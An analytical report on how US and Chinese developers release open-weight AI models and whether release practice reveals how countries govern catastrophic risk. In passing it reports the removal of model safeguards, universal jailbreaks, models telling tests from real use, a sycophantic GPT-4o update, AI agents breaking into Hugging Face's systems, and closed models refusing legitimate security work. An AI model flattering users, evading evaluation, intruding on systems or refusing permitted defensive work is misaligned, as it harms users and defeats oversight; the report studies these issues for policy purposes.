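# How US and Chinese AI developers release open-weight models, and whether release practice shows how well a country governs catastrophic risk

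## What an open-weight release is and why it matters for catastrophic risk

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish the parameters of many of their strongest models. In the United States, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and, since 2026, Meta keep their strongest models closed and publish smaller ones or none. The difference matters for catastrophic risk because a developer that has published a model can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of mass harm, mainly from biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control of AI systems.

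Release practice has also become a way of judging how well countries govern catastrophic risk. A release norm is the usual practice of a developer, or of most developers in a country, on whether, when and after what checks to publish a model's parameters. These norms attract attention as evidence because anyone can check whether a model is on a public website and when it appeared. Most safety work, by contrast, happens inside companies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that outsiders cannot verify whether a developer follows its published safety framework, or whether that framework works.

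### What a download contains

A trained language model is mostly a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training adjusts them repeatedly until the model does well on its training data. The weights and the code that combines them determine how the model answers. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone who downloads the weights gets the result of that spending without repeating it.

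Most people who use AI never handle the weights. A person who types a question into ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, sends it to computers that OpenAI controls. The model runs there, and only the answer comes back. Programmers can connect their own software to a model in the same way, through an interface called an API. A closed model is one that people can use only through the developer's own service or a licensed host.

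Users of an open-weight model copy its files and run them on their own machines or on rented cloud computers, so by default the developer does not see their requests. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that some companies specialise in running open models for paying customers, and that a developer could work with these companies on monitoring because they know which models they are running. Monitoring is hardest when people run a model on their own computers, because no such company is involved. Anyone can download the weights, but the largest models need a great deal of computing power and skill to run.

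Access to a model comes in degrees. Some closed developers let customers adapt a model without giving them its weights, and some open developers publish far more than weights. A developer may offer its smaller models for download but not its flagship, the most capable general-purpose model it has announced as of a given date.

People often call downloadable models "open source", but this usually overstates how open they are. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* requires a system to come with all the necessary code, data and parameters, on legal terms that the organisation approves. Most open-weight developers keep their training data and training code private, so outsiders can run and change the models but cannot rebuild them from scratch or inspect what went into them. Some developers also attach restrictive licences, as Meta did with its Llama models.

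The weights matter most for catastrophic risk because a person needs nothing else to use the model for a new purpose. Licence terms offer little protection. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

### Hosted safeguards and weight-level safeguards

Developers use two kinds of safeguards. Hosted safeguards run on the developer's servers, around the model, and include filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, identity checks on customers, and the power to close an account. Weight-level safeguards are part of the model itself. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, or can keep hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it.

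Safeguards that run on a developer's servers don't apply when someone downloads a model and runs it elsewhere. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), published with the company's first open-weight language models since 2019, warns businesses that they may need to add safeguards to match the protections built into OpenAI's hosted products. Several developers, including Alibaba and Nvidia, publish filters alongside their weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Beijing-linked safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, still credits them with preventing accidental misuse and deterring unsophisticated actors.

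Safeguards built into a model's weights are still there after someone downloads it, but a determined user can remove them. Casper and colleagues argue that this is true of any model given enough effort, so developers can at most make removal burdensome. They count thousands of open-weight text models that people have already altered to remove safeguards. Most users don't need the skill to do this themselves, because a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and republish the result for everybody else. A business can also weaken a model's refusals without noticing when it customises the model for a harmless task.

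Some weight-level safeguards last longer than others. A model that never learned a subject is harder to misuse than one that refuses to discuss it but retains the knowledge. Bengio and colleagues report that removing harmful material from training data can be ten times as effective against later harmful modification as defences added after training. They warn that it may also reduce some useful abilities, whereas Tse and colleagues read recent studies as showing no loss on unrelated tasks. The method looks most promising for biology. It is much less clear whether it can work for hacking, since attackers and defenders need largely the same knowledge.

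This changes what a developer has to test. Testing a model as released, with its refusals intact, gives only a minimum estimate of the harm it could do. A tampering evaluation measures what the model can do after someone has modified it to remove its safeguards. Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get out of it, and to treat it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than they would a closed one.

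Closed models have weaknesses too. Users still get past hosted safeguards at a high rate, and services that let customers adapt closed models can also weaken refusals. If someone stole the weights, none of the hosted safeguards would apply, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025. Still, the developer of a closed model can at least respond when a protection fails.

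### Why publication is permanent

Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two releases by the same company. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished rolling out the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and required no action from users.

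OpenAI published gpt-oss that August, and no comparable remedy exists for it. If someone found a serious fault, OpenAI could publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but every existing copy would still work. Casper and colleagues put downloads of the larger model at over three million a month. OpenAI acknowledged at release that if attackers modified the models, it could not add further mitigations or revoke access. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, can delete the copies it hosts. That would stop many casual users, but not someone who has already saved the files or can find them elsewhere.

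Sycophancy is far less dangerous than a biological weapon, and a rollback cannot reverse an attack that has already taken place, though it can stop the next one. Before OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update, its automated tests had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead anyway. Because OpenAI hosted the model and could roll back the update, the effects of that misjudgement lasted only a few days. A developer that publishes weights has to rely on the checks it makes before release. Those checks are becoming less dependable because, as Bengio and colleagues report, models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use.

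A developer can publish a model's weights at any time, but nobody can take them back afterward, so waiting preserves the choice. This is the case for staged release, in which a developer publishes weights only after a period of restricted access and testing. Staging gives testers time to find problems and defenders time to prepare, but the final publication is still irreversible.

### What open weights make possible

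The permanence of an open-weight release is useful for research, because a downloaded model stays exactly as it was. Companies regularly retire their closed models, and researchers can then no longer repeat experiments that relied on them.

Outsiders can also inspect an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Independent researchers and government testers can compare a company's claims with what the model does. The government testers include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the standards agency NIST, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). This access makes it more likely that someone will find what matters, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone will look or that those who do will find it.

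Open weights help safety research because interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, often requires access to the weights, which an ordinary API does not provide. Casper and colleagues mention that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier. Safeguards on hosted models can also get in the way of legitimate research. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a project that simulated human behaviour online, including toxic speech, which most closed models would have suppressed. They also note that researchers who have the weights but not the training data cannot trace a bias to its source, or tell whether a model scored well on a test because it had seen the questions.

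Open models also give users control over their data. A hospital can run one on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. People without a reliable internet connection can use one too.

Wider access is perhaps the largest benefit. Very few organisations can afford to train a leading model, and open weights let the rest build on existing ones. Developers can adapt a model to a language that a large company has no commercial reason to serve. They can also decide what the model should and should not say, whereas the developer of a closed model decides this for all its users. Kapoor and colleagues expect more competition among companies that build on these models, though not among the few that supply the chips.

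These benefits directly affect catastrophic risk. Security teams can run an open model on their own systems to look for weaknesses, without depending on a handful of providers, so a release that helps attackers also helps the people defending against them. Tse and colleagues think the net effect depends on whether defenders adapt faster than open models improve and reach hostile users. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept.

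### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. Publishing a model that could help with an attack does not necessarily make the world more dangerous, because attackers may already have equally good help.

The risk that a release adds depends on what attackers could already use. Suppose, for illustration, that a hundred groups want to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack, and that two would succeed in a given year with the tools they have. A developer then publishes a model with which ten would succeed. If nothing comparable exists, the release adds eight successful attacks a year. If another developer had already published a similar model with which nine would succeed, the same release adds one, although ten attacks a year follow it in both cases.

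Kapoor and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. An analyst names the threat and the people behind it, works out how much risk exists without open models and what defences are in place, looks for evidence that open models add to that risk, asks how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions. They judged six of seven earlier misuse studies incomplete by this standard. Their preliminary analysis found low marginal risk in the automated discovery of software flaws and considerable risk in fake sexual images of real people. They wrote in early 2024, when Llama 2 was a leading open model, and expected the answers to change as models improved, so their finding on software flaws can't be assumed to hold for the models of 2026.

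Small increases in risk also add up. In the earlier example of two successful attacks a year, suppose eight developers in turn each publish a model slightly better than the last, and each model adds one attack a year. All eight can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet the yearly total rises from two to ten. Bengio and colleagues raise this problem. The only obvious solution is to measure the whole series against a fixed starting point, as well as each release against the one before.

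Closed models are also a difficult baseline. If a closed model could already help an attacker, then the more often its safeguards fail in practice, the less risk an equally capable open model adds. An analyst therefore has to find out how well those safeguards work rather than assume an answer.

Assessing marginal risk complicates comparisons between countries, because the baseline includes what foreign developers have published. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities available in open models, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close. A developer in any country can make the same argument by pointing to a rival's release. A low marginal risk may therefore mean that the developer was careful or that someone else published first.

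## Four views of what release practice says about a country

Some people take the contrast between Chinese and American release practice as a sign that China governs catastrophic risk badly. Others think publishing is itself a way of governing the risk, and that the closed American companies are the ones to worry about. Industry analysts mostly explain the difference by money, chips and competition, which would make it a poor guide to governance. Researchers who study open-weight models tend to care less about whether a developer publishes than about whether its checks get stricter as its models get more dangerous.

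Most people who hold these views are arguing about companies or about what a law should allow. They rarely explain why a developer's conduct would be evidence of how its country governs, and several of their arguments are weakest on this point.

### Weak safeguards as a sign of weak governance

In June 2026 Z.ai published GLM-5.2. SaferAI, an AI safety nonprofit, tested it and found it only a few months behind leading American models on hacking and biology tasks. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hazardous tasks SaferAI set, whereas Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concluded that a model's safeguards matter as much as its abilities.

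Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave a more specific warning in August. He wrote in *The Defender's Window* that OpenAI had begun earlier in the year to release its hacking capabilities only to trusted defenders, and that other companies had since published open-weight models only a few months behind. He expected another such model at the end of that month and thought it likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The Next Web pointed out in *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* that his post linked to GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model.

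Put together, and extended to countries, the argument runs as follows.

1. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones at hacking. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable in this respect as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier.
2. Once people run a model on their own machines, nobody can enforce its safeguards or take it back. UK AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.
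3. Attackers adapt faster than their victims. Papadatos's example is a ransomware crew, which can change tactics in a week when a hospital cannot.
4. Developers therefore "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities", as Papadatos puts it, and a government in control of catastrophic risk would stop one that tried.
5. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 without a safety framework for it, and the Chinese government let it.

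Conclusion: China does not have effective control over the catastrophic risks that its developers create.

Most of the reasoning comes from Papadatos, but he applies it to the industry as a whole. Brockman does not mention China, and he concludes that companies should use the next few months to secure their systems. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has criticised a Chinese developer, but for copying. He said that Moonshot AI had trained its Kimi K3 model on outputs from Anthropic's Fable 5, Fortune (2026) reports. Most AI vendors' terms forbid this practice, known as distillation. Whether Moonshot did it has little bearing on whether K3 was safe to publish.

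Graham Webster of Stanford offers better support for judging a country by its companies' release practices. He notes that Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. A government that already polices chatbots' political output could presumably also require tests for hacking ability. On this reading, China has the means to control dangerous releases but has chosen other priorities.

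The same reasoning also counts against the United States. The Trump administration told developers in August that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to two people quoted anonymously in The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). An American company that published a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would not have gone through those tests either. If American practice looks safer, that is largely because a few companies have decided to keep their best models closed, and they could change that decision.

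A closed release does not show that a company has its risks under control either. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the end of July, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. Weeks later, Brockman admitted that the company had underestimated its models' real-world hacking abilities. A closed developer can still fix such faults, but judging a company only by whether it releases its weights overlooks much of how it handles risk.

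Zvi Mowshowitz makes the legal version of the case in *AI #179 Part 2*, while discussing an American bill, the FRONTIER Act. He argues that no law can both guarantee that anyone may post any open model, whatever the government later decides, and deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. This seems right, but it applies only to an unconditional guarantee. It doesn't count against a law that lets developers publish by default and gives a regulator the power to block particular releases, or against a country where most models are open.

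### Openness as a form of governance

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first tried to defend the company with an American model, but its restrictions on security work made it useless for this, so they switched to GLM-5.2. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Other defenders have also been refused help. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes a software team whose security requests were refused by both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

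So the model that critics cite as proof of poor governance also helped the victim of a closed developer's mistake. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, generalised from such cases in his August 10, 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that if only one person had a superhuman hacking system, that person could break into almost anything. If everybody had one, people would use them to find and fix security holes, and systems would end up more secure than they are today.

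His argument, with the case for outside scrutiny added, comes to this.

1. Nobody can be trusted to hold the most capable AI alone. People's values conflict, so "there is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence".
2. People and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check, provided that they have comparable tools.
3. Wide access helps defenders more than attackers. More people look for flaws and fix them, and police and armed forces have more computing power with which to run the same models.
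4. Outsiders can examine a published model for themselves, whereas they depend on a closed developer's permission and its word.
5. Publishing weights spreads tools and allows examination to a degree that hosted access does not.

On one view, developers that publish their models help govern catastrophic risk, and a country where they do so is in that respect better governed than one where a few companies keep their best models to themselves.

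Zuckerberg would not accept the second half of that conclusion, at least if the country is China. He wants the United States to lead in open models and supports export controls on chips. But he opposes restrictions on foreign open models because he thinks they would only leave people with worse AI. In a speech quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, China's president, Xi Jinping, called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" and for the prevention of "new historical injustice in AI". His concern there is which countries get access to the technology. He has also stressed "human control" over AI, but his call for fair access is not a claim that open release is safe.

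Much depends on whether defenders gain more than attackers. Papadatos thinks Delangue overstates the defenders' advantage. Brockman and Zuckerberg are closer on this than their companies' products suggest. Both expect AI to make software more secure in the end, but they disagree about the months before then. Brockman wants defenders to have the strongest tools first and fears that open releases cut their head start short. Zuckerberg doesn't want the public to wait, but he too proposes that developers give the government unfinished versions of new models so that its engineers can patch critical systems early, and he allows that the government might need "some period of advantage". Both therefore accept a head start for defenders, but they differ on how long it should last and who should go without the models in the meantime.

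Zuckerberg's claim about computing power is also truer of some defenders than others. A police force can probably run more copies of a model than a criminal gang, but a small hospital under attack by that gang may not be able to.

Biology is a harder case for him. He notes that people have been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because it is less profitable than hacking. He would rather control physical materials than knowledge, and says that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer of open models could change only its future releases.

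The arguments that open weights allow scrutiny and spread power are also overstated. Published weights do not reveal the training data, and James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist who thinks open ecosystems win in the long run, warns that "we might not know what's in there". Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than an ordinary computer can hold. Publishing a model of that size spreads control from one company to the firms that can afford to host it, but not to everyone.

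Meta's conduct suggests Zuckerberg doesn't rely on openness alone. He says the company's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. On the day the essay appeared, Meta published Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a single graphics card, but kept its flagship, Muse Spark, closed.

### Release as a commercial and strategic choice

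A simpler explanation is that developers publish weights when doing so benefits them. Two long studies, both written for American institutions that follow Chinese policy, set out most of the motives. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) was written for Stanford's DigiChina project, and *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

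1. Companies choose the form of release that best suits their finances, their supply of chips and their reputation.
2. Chinese developers are short of computing power, earn little from software at home and meet distrust abroad, so publishing costs them little and gains them a great deal.
3. The leading American developers have the chips and the paying customers, and they would be giving away their main asset.
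4. Companies have changed their practice when their competitive position changed, under the same government and much the same rules.

Conclusion: release practice shows where a company stands in the market and says little about how its country governs catastrophic risk.

Moonshot AI's release of Kimi K3 shows how a shortage of computing power can encourage open release. The company unveiled the model on July 17, 2026, and stopped taking new subscribers three days later because it could not serve them, but it still planned to publish the weights by July 27. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that once the weights are out, other companies can host the model on hardware they have already bought. Moonshot then reaches people it had no capacity to serve and can keep selling its own subscriptions. American export controls have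 limited Chinese access to advanced chips since 2022, and Chan says the controls make open release more attractive but do not fully explain it.

The gap in resources is large, though hard to measure. Luong cites an estimate that four American companies spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, against less than $40 billion for China's major cloud providers. Another estimate she mentions puts the Chinese figure at $98 billion, which is still less than a third of the American total.

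Open models may also help China's chip industry. A chip maker can adapt a published model to its hardware without asking anyone, and customers who then run the model have a reason to buy the chips. There is less evidence for this motive than for the shortage of computing power. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers have tuned their models to the chips available in China. Luong describes a policy of reducing dependence on foreign technology, under which the governments of Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' power bills by up to half. Neither source shows that a developer published a particular model to sell Chinese chips.

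Distrust abroad gives Chinese developers a more direct incentive to release weights. Many foreign companies would hesitate to send their data to a server in China, but they can download a Chinese model and run it at home. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, argued in a piece summarised by Semafor that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server rather than who made the model. Landay is less sure, because a company cannot fully examine what it has downloaded. Still, a Chinese developer that offered only a hosted service would lose customers who share either view.

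Chinese developers also give up less revenue by publishing. Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software, which Luong gives as one reason for low prices. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost about $1.20 per million tokens (the pieces of text developers charge by), compared with $4.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, though the two models had the same score on a widely used index of capability. Popularity also brings rewards other than revenue. Researchers at Chinese companies said they wanted credibility among peers worldwide, and Alibaba's Qwen became the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face in September 2025.

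The leading American companies have different commercial incentives. Luong explains that their advantage rests on training methods and data that they guard as trade secrets, and that keeping the weights private helps protect them. Zuckerberg, whose company has both released and withheld weights, writes that even a two-month lead is "incredibly valuable" because rivals copy innovations so quickly. A company with such a lead and customers who pay for it has a strong commercial reason to keep its weights private, whatever it thinks about the risk of biological weapons.

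Public arguments about safety often match these interests. OpenAI and Anthropic have raised concerns about Chinese open models with American regulators, while Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, has opposed restrictions, according to La Nación's *Mark Zuckerberg pide a EE.UU. abrir el juego de la IA* (2026). Looser rules for open models would help Meta against both rivals, according to Khaleej Times' *Meta pushes global AI vision amid race with OpenAI, Anthropic and China* (2026). The arguments may still be right, but these interests are a reason to look for evidence from people with less at stake.

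Two companies that changed course provide a good test of the commercial explanation. Baidu's chief executive had been among China's strongest advocates of closed models, but in June 2025 the company published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute this to pressure from the success of its open competitors. Baidu's position had changed but its government had not, as the commercial explanation predicts.

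Meta fits the commercial explanation less neatly. For years it was one of the few American giants to give away its main models. After it fell behind OpenAI and Anthropic, it built a closed model, and in July 2026 it began charging for access. If trailing companies always publish their models to catch up, Meta should have become more open. It may still have had commercial reasons, since it had spent heavily and could serve customers on its own machines. But then "commercial position" has to cover cash, computing power and rivals, which makes it flexible enough to explain almost any decision after the fact. The explanation would be more convincing if it led to a prediction that could fail, such as that a Chinese developer that gets plenty of chips and paying customers will start to hold back its best model, whatever Beijing's safety policy.

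It is also unclear how much the Chinese government drives open release. Luong leaves open whether China's approach reflects "genuine strategic preference or adaptation to necessity". Meinhardt and colleagues think government support has been a substantial cause but not the only one, and that it is not guaranteed to continue. To the extent that the government steers developers towards open release, the practice is partly national policy, but that policy is about growth and technological independence.

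A deeper objection is that even if every Chinese release had a purely commercial motive, the releases could still show how well China governs. Governing a dangerous industry largely consists of stopping companies from doing profitable things that put other people at risk. If a developer publishes a model that could help to kill thousands of people, its government has failed, whatever the developer's motive. The commercial explanation is therefore a reason to disregard releases when judging governance only while the models are fairly harmless.

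### Whether checks grow with capability

This suggests looking at how a developer's practice changes over time. *Beyond the Binary*, by Özcan and colleagues, proposes tiers of release, and its summary calls for risk assessment and demonstrated safety to decide how open a model should be "rather than ideology or commercial pressure". Stephen Casper, who led the study of open-weight safeguards described earlier, argued in a talk, *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, that the risk of such models is manageable and that methods exist to "meaningfully mitigate" it. The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, similarly accepts that openness may be worth its risks for weaker models.

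1. The danger of a release depends on what the model can do and what attackers already have, so the same decision can be harmless one year and reckless two years later.
2. A developer can reduce the danger before it publishes, by filtering its training data, running tampering evaluations and staging the release.
3. These measures cost time and money, and a developer that does not take the risk seriously will let them fall behind as its models improve.
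4. A closed model needs checks that grow as well, because users can defeat its safeguards, thieves can steal it, and it can cause harm during the developer's own tests.

We can judge how well a country governs catastrophic risk by whether checks tighten as models become more dangerous and whether anyone can make developers apply them, neither of which we can learn from the release of a model alone.

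The two ways of judging can give opposite results. One developer might publish a weak model without testing it, test its next model for biological hazards, and hold back the third until outside experts had tried to misuse it. Another might keep three equally capable models closed and run the same few tests on each. Someone who looks only at publication would prefer the closed developer, while someone who looks at the trend in testing would prefer the open one and want to know why the other's tests had not changed.

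Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, but it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of testing because of the model's hacking ability, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai seems to have applied stricter checks to a more capable model, but the restriction was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before they can use the most dangerous capabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* concludes that the delay lent credibility to both sides. However, Meinhardt and colleagues found that Alibaba and DeepSeek attached looser licence terms to their more capable models of 2025 than to those of 2024. Licences stop few determined attackers, so this matters less than the testing, but it shows that greater capability has not always brought greater caution.

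This approach also needs a rule for cases where no check is enough. Mowshowitz thinks open-weight frontier models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. If he is right, the only proportionate check above some level of ability is to withhold the weights, and the approach differs from that of critics of open release only on where that level lies. Tse and colleagues accept part of his point by setting a lower danger threshold for open models.

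The other weakness is that the evidence most relevant to governance is the hardest to collect. Publication is easy to observe, but outsiders cannot easily see whether two weeks of testing could have ended in a decision not to publish, or whether the developer had fixed the date from the start. A developer or a government could therefore learn to appear cautious without being cautious.

### Six questions on which the views part

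1. Is the pattern national? The arguments that China governs badly, and that it governs well, both need a real difference between countries. Baidu was closed until 2025, and the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab released an open-weight model as its first in July 2026. If a company's size and market position predict its practice better than its nationality does, neither argument gets as far as a conclusion about countries.

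2. Do safeguards differ? An independent tracker of how models behave as autonomous agents found that open-weight models fared worst, according to Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. That is a difference between open and closed models. To learn something about countries one would have to compare Chinese open models with American open models of similar ability, and look at what each developer did before release.

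3. Do the releases add risk? UK AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months, where for most of 2025 the gap was six to ten. Critics see defenders losing time. Defenders of openness see models that can do little which closed ones could not do already, and they can point to Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2. Which side is right depends on how well closed models' safeguards hold and on how much defenders manage to repair in those months.

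4. Does practice respond to danger? The commercial explanation predicts that developers will publish when it suits them, even as their models improve at hacking. Evidence of delays, new tests or withheld models would count against it, particularly where the caution cost the developer something.

5. Does the state have a hand in it? A release norm says most about a government that could have changed it. If Beijing encourages publication and has the power to stop it, Chinese releases partly reflect its judgement about risk. If American companies stay closed for their own reasons, Washington deserves little credit for it.

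6. Does release practice predict other safety conduct? A developer also has to secure its own systems, report incidents and act on bad test results, and outsiders see much less of this. The closed company whose agents broke into Hugging Face is one case in which keeping weights private did not go along with keeping models under control. One case cannot settle the matter, and a fair test would need several developers of each kind, in both countries, whose conduct behind closed doors outsiders have been able to examine.

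## How often each developer publishes weights, and what it keeps closed

In late 2026, you would be right more often than not if you guessed that a Chinese developer publishes the weights of its best model and a US developer does not. The guess would have been less reliable a year earlier, when Alibaba kept its strongest model closed and Meta was still publishing its own.

Counting only flagship models is a better way to compare developers than counting every downloadable model. Alibaba claims more than 460 Qwen releases, according to eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits*, but a company could publish that many small models while withholding the one that would help an attacker most. For each flagship since January 2025, the count records whether the developer published the weights, how many days after the announcement, and under what licence.

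Lag is the time from the launch of the finished model, not a preview, to the publication of its weights. An open model with a single release date gets a lag of zero, though the true lag may be a day or two. A flagship without published weights counts as closed, although its developer could still publish them later.

### Working out a lag

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and began selling access through its own apps and API. At that point, the model's Hugging Face page, *Kimi-K3* (Moonshot AI, 2026), had a countdown to July 27 and no files. Moonshot uploaded the files, 1.56 terabytes in total, on July 27, 11 days after the announcement (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Scientific American dates the announcement to July 17, which would make the gap ten days.

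For those days Moonshot was the only company that could offer K3. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* notes that this turned interest in the model into paying customers. A short delay before releasing weights can therefore be profitable, regardless of any testing done in the meantime.

Other Chinese flagship models of 2026 followed a similar timetable. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on October 23 and promised the weights by November 4, as The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reported. Moonshot published them on November 4, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, a lag of 12 days. Z.ai's delay for GLM-5.3 was two weeks.

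Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max nine days after the model's launch, or about four weeks after its preview. Global Times reported that the company launched the model on August 3 and said the weights would follow the next week. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026) reports that Alibaba announced the release of the weights late on August 12. The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max takes on long-horizon AI tasks* (2026) notes that customers could already use a preview in mid-July.

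### The record by developer

Most of the dates and access labels below up to May 2026, including the terms "unrestricted" and "restricted use", come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models. Later entries come from the developers' pages and press reports. A dash marks a gap.

| Developer | Flagships with published weights | Flagships kept closed | Days from announcement to weights | Licence |
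|---|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | | | | |
| DeepSeek | R1 (January 2025), V3.2 (December 2025); — for the V4 series (2026) | — | 0 | Unrestricted; — for V4 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B (July 2025), Qwen3.8-Max (August 2026) | Qwen3-Max (September 2025), Qwen3.6-Max-Preview (April 2026), Qwen3.7-Max (2026) | 0 for Qwen3-235B; 9 for Qwen3.8-Max | Unrestricted for Qwen3-235B; Alibaba's own for Qwen3.8-Max |
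| Moonshot AI | K2 (July 2025), K2 Thinking (November 2025), K2.5 (January 2026), K2.6 (April 2026), K3 (July 2026), K3.1 Pro (October 2026) | — | 0 up to K2.6; 11 for K3; 12 for K3.1 Pro | Modified MIT for K2; Moonshot's own for K3 and K3.1 Pro |
| Z.ai | GLM-4.6 (September 2025), GLM-4.7 (December 2025), GLM-5 (February 2026), GLM-5.2 (June 2026), GLM-5.3 (2026) | — | 0 up to GLM-5; — for GLM-5.2; about 14 for GLM-5.3 | Unrestricted up to GLM-5; — after |
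| MiniMax | — for language models; H3, a video model (August 2026) | — | 0 for H3 | — |
| Baidu | Ernie 4.5 (weights June 2025) | — | — | — |
| ByteDance | — | Doubao series | — | — |
| **United States** | | | | |
| Meta | Llama 4 (April 2025) | Muse Spark (April 2026) | 0 for Llama 4 | Meta's own |
| OpenAI | None; gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) is a smaller model | GPT-5 (August 2025) through GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Not applicable | Unrestricted for gpt-oss |
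| Google | None; Gemma 4 31B (April 2026) is a smaller model | Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) through Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | Not applicable | Restricted use for Gemma 4 |
| Anthropic | None | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) through Claude Opus 5.5 (2026) | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| xAI | — | Grok 4 (July 2025) | — | — |
| Nvidia | Enterprise models (October 2026) | — | — | — |
| Reflection | Enterprise models (October 2026) | — | — | — |

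Of the seven Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have clearly published the weights of a flagship model in the past year. MiniMax probably has too, since The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025*, a summary of the Stanford study by Meinhardt and colleagues, lists it among the companies that openly publish strong models. Baidu has published some of its flagships. ByteDance sells Doubao, its main model family, only as a hosted service.

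The five US companies with the best-known models all keep their flagships closed. The exceptions are firms with a different business, such as the chipmaker Nvidia and the start-up Reflection. PYMNTS reported that both had released models that companies can run on their own servers, and that Reflection had more than 40 partners at launch, including Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. Thinking Machines Lab, another start-up, had already released the weights of its first model in July.

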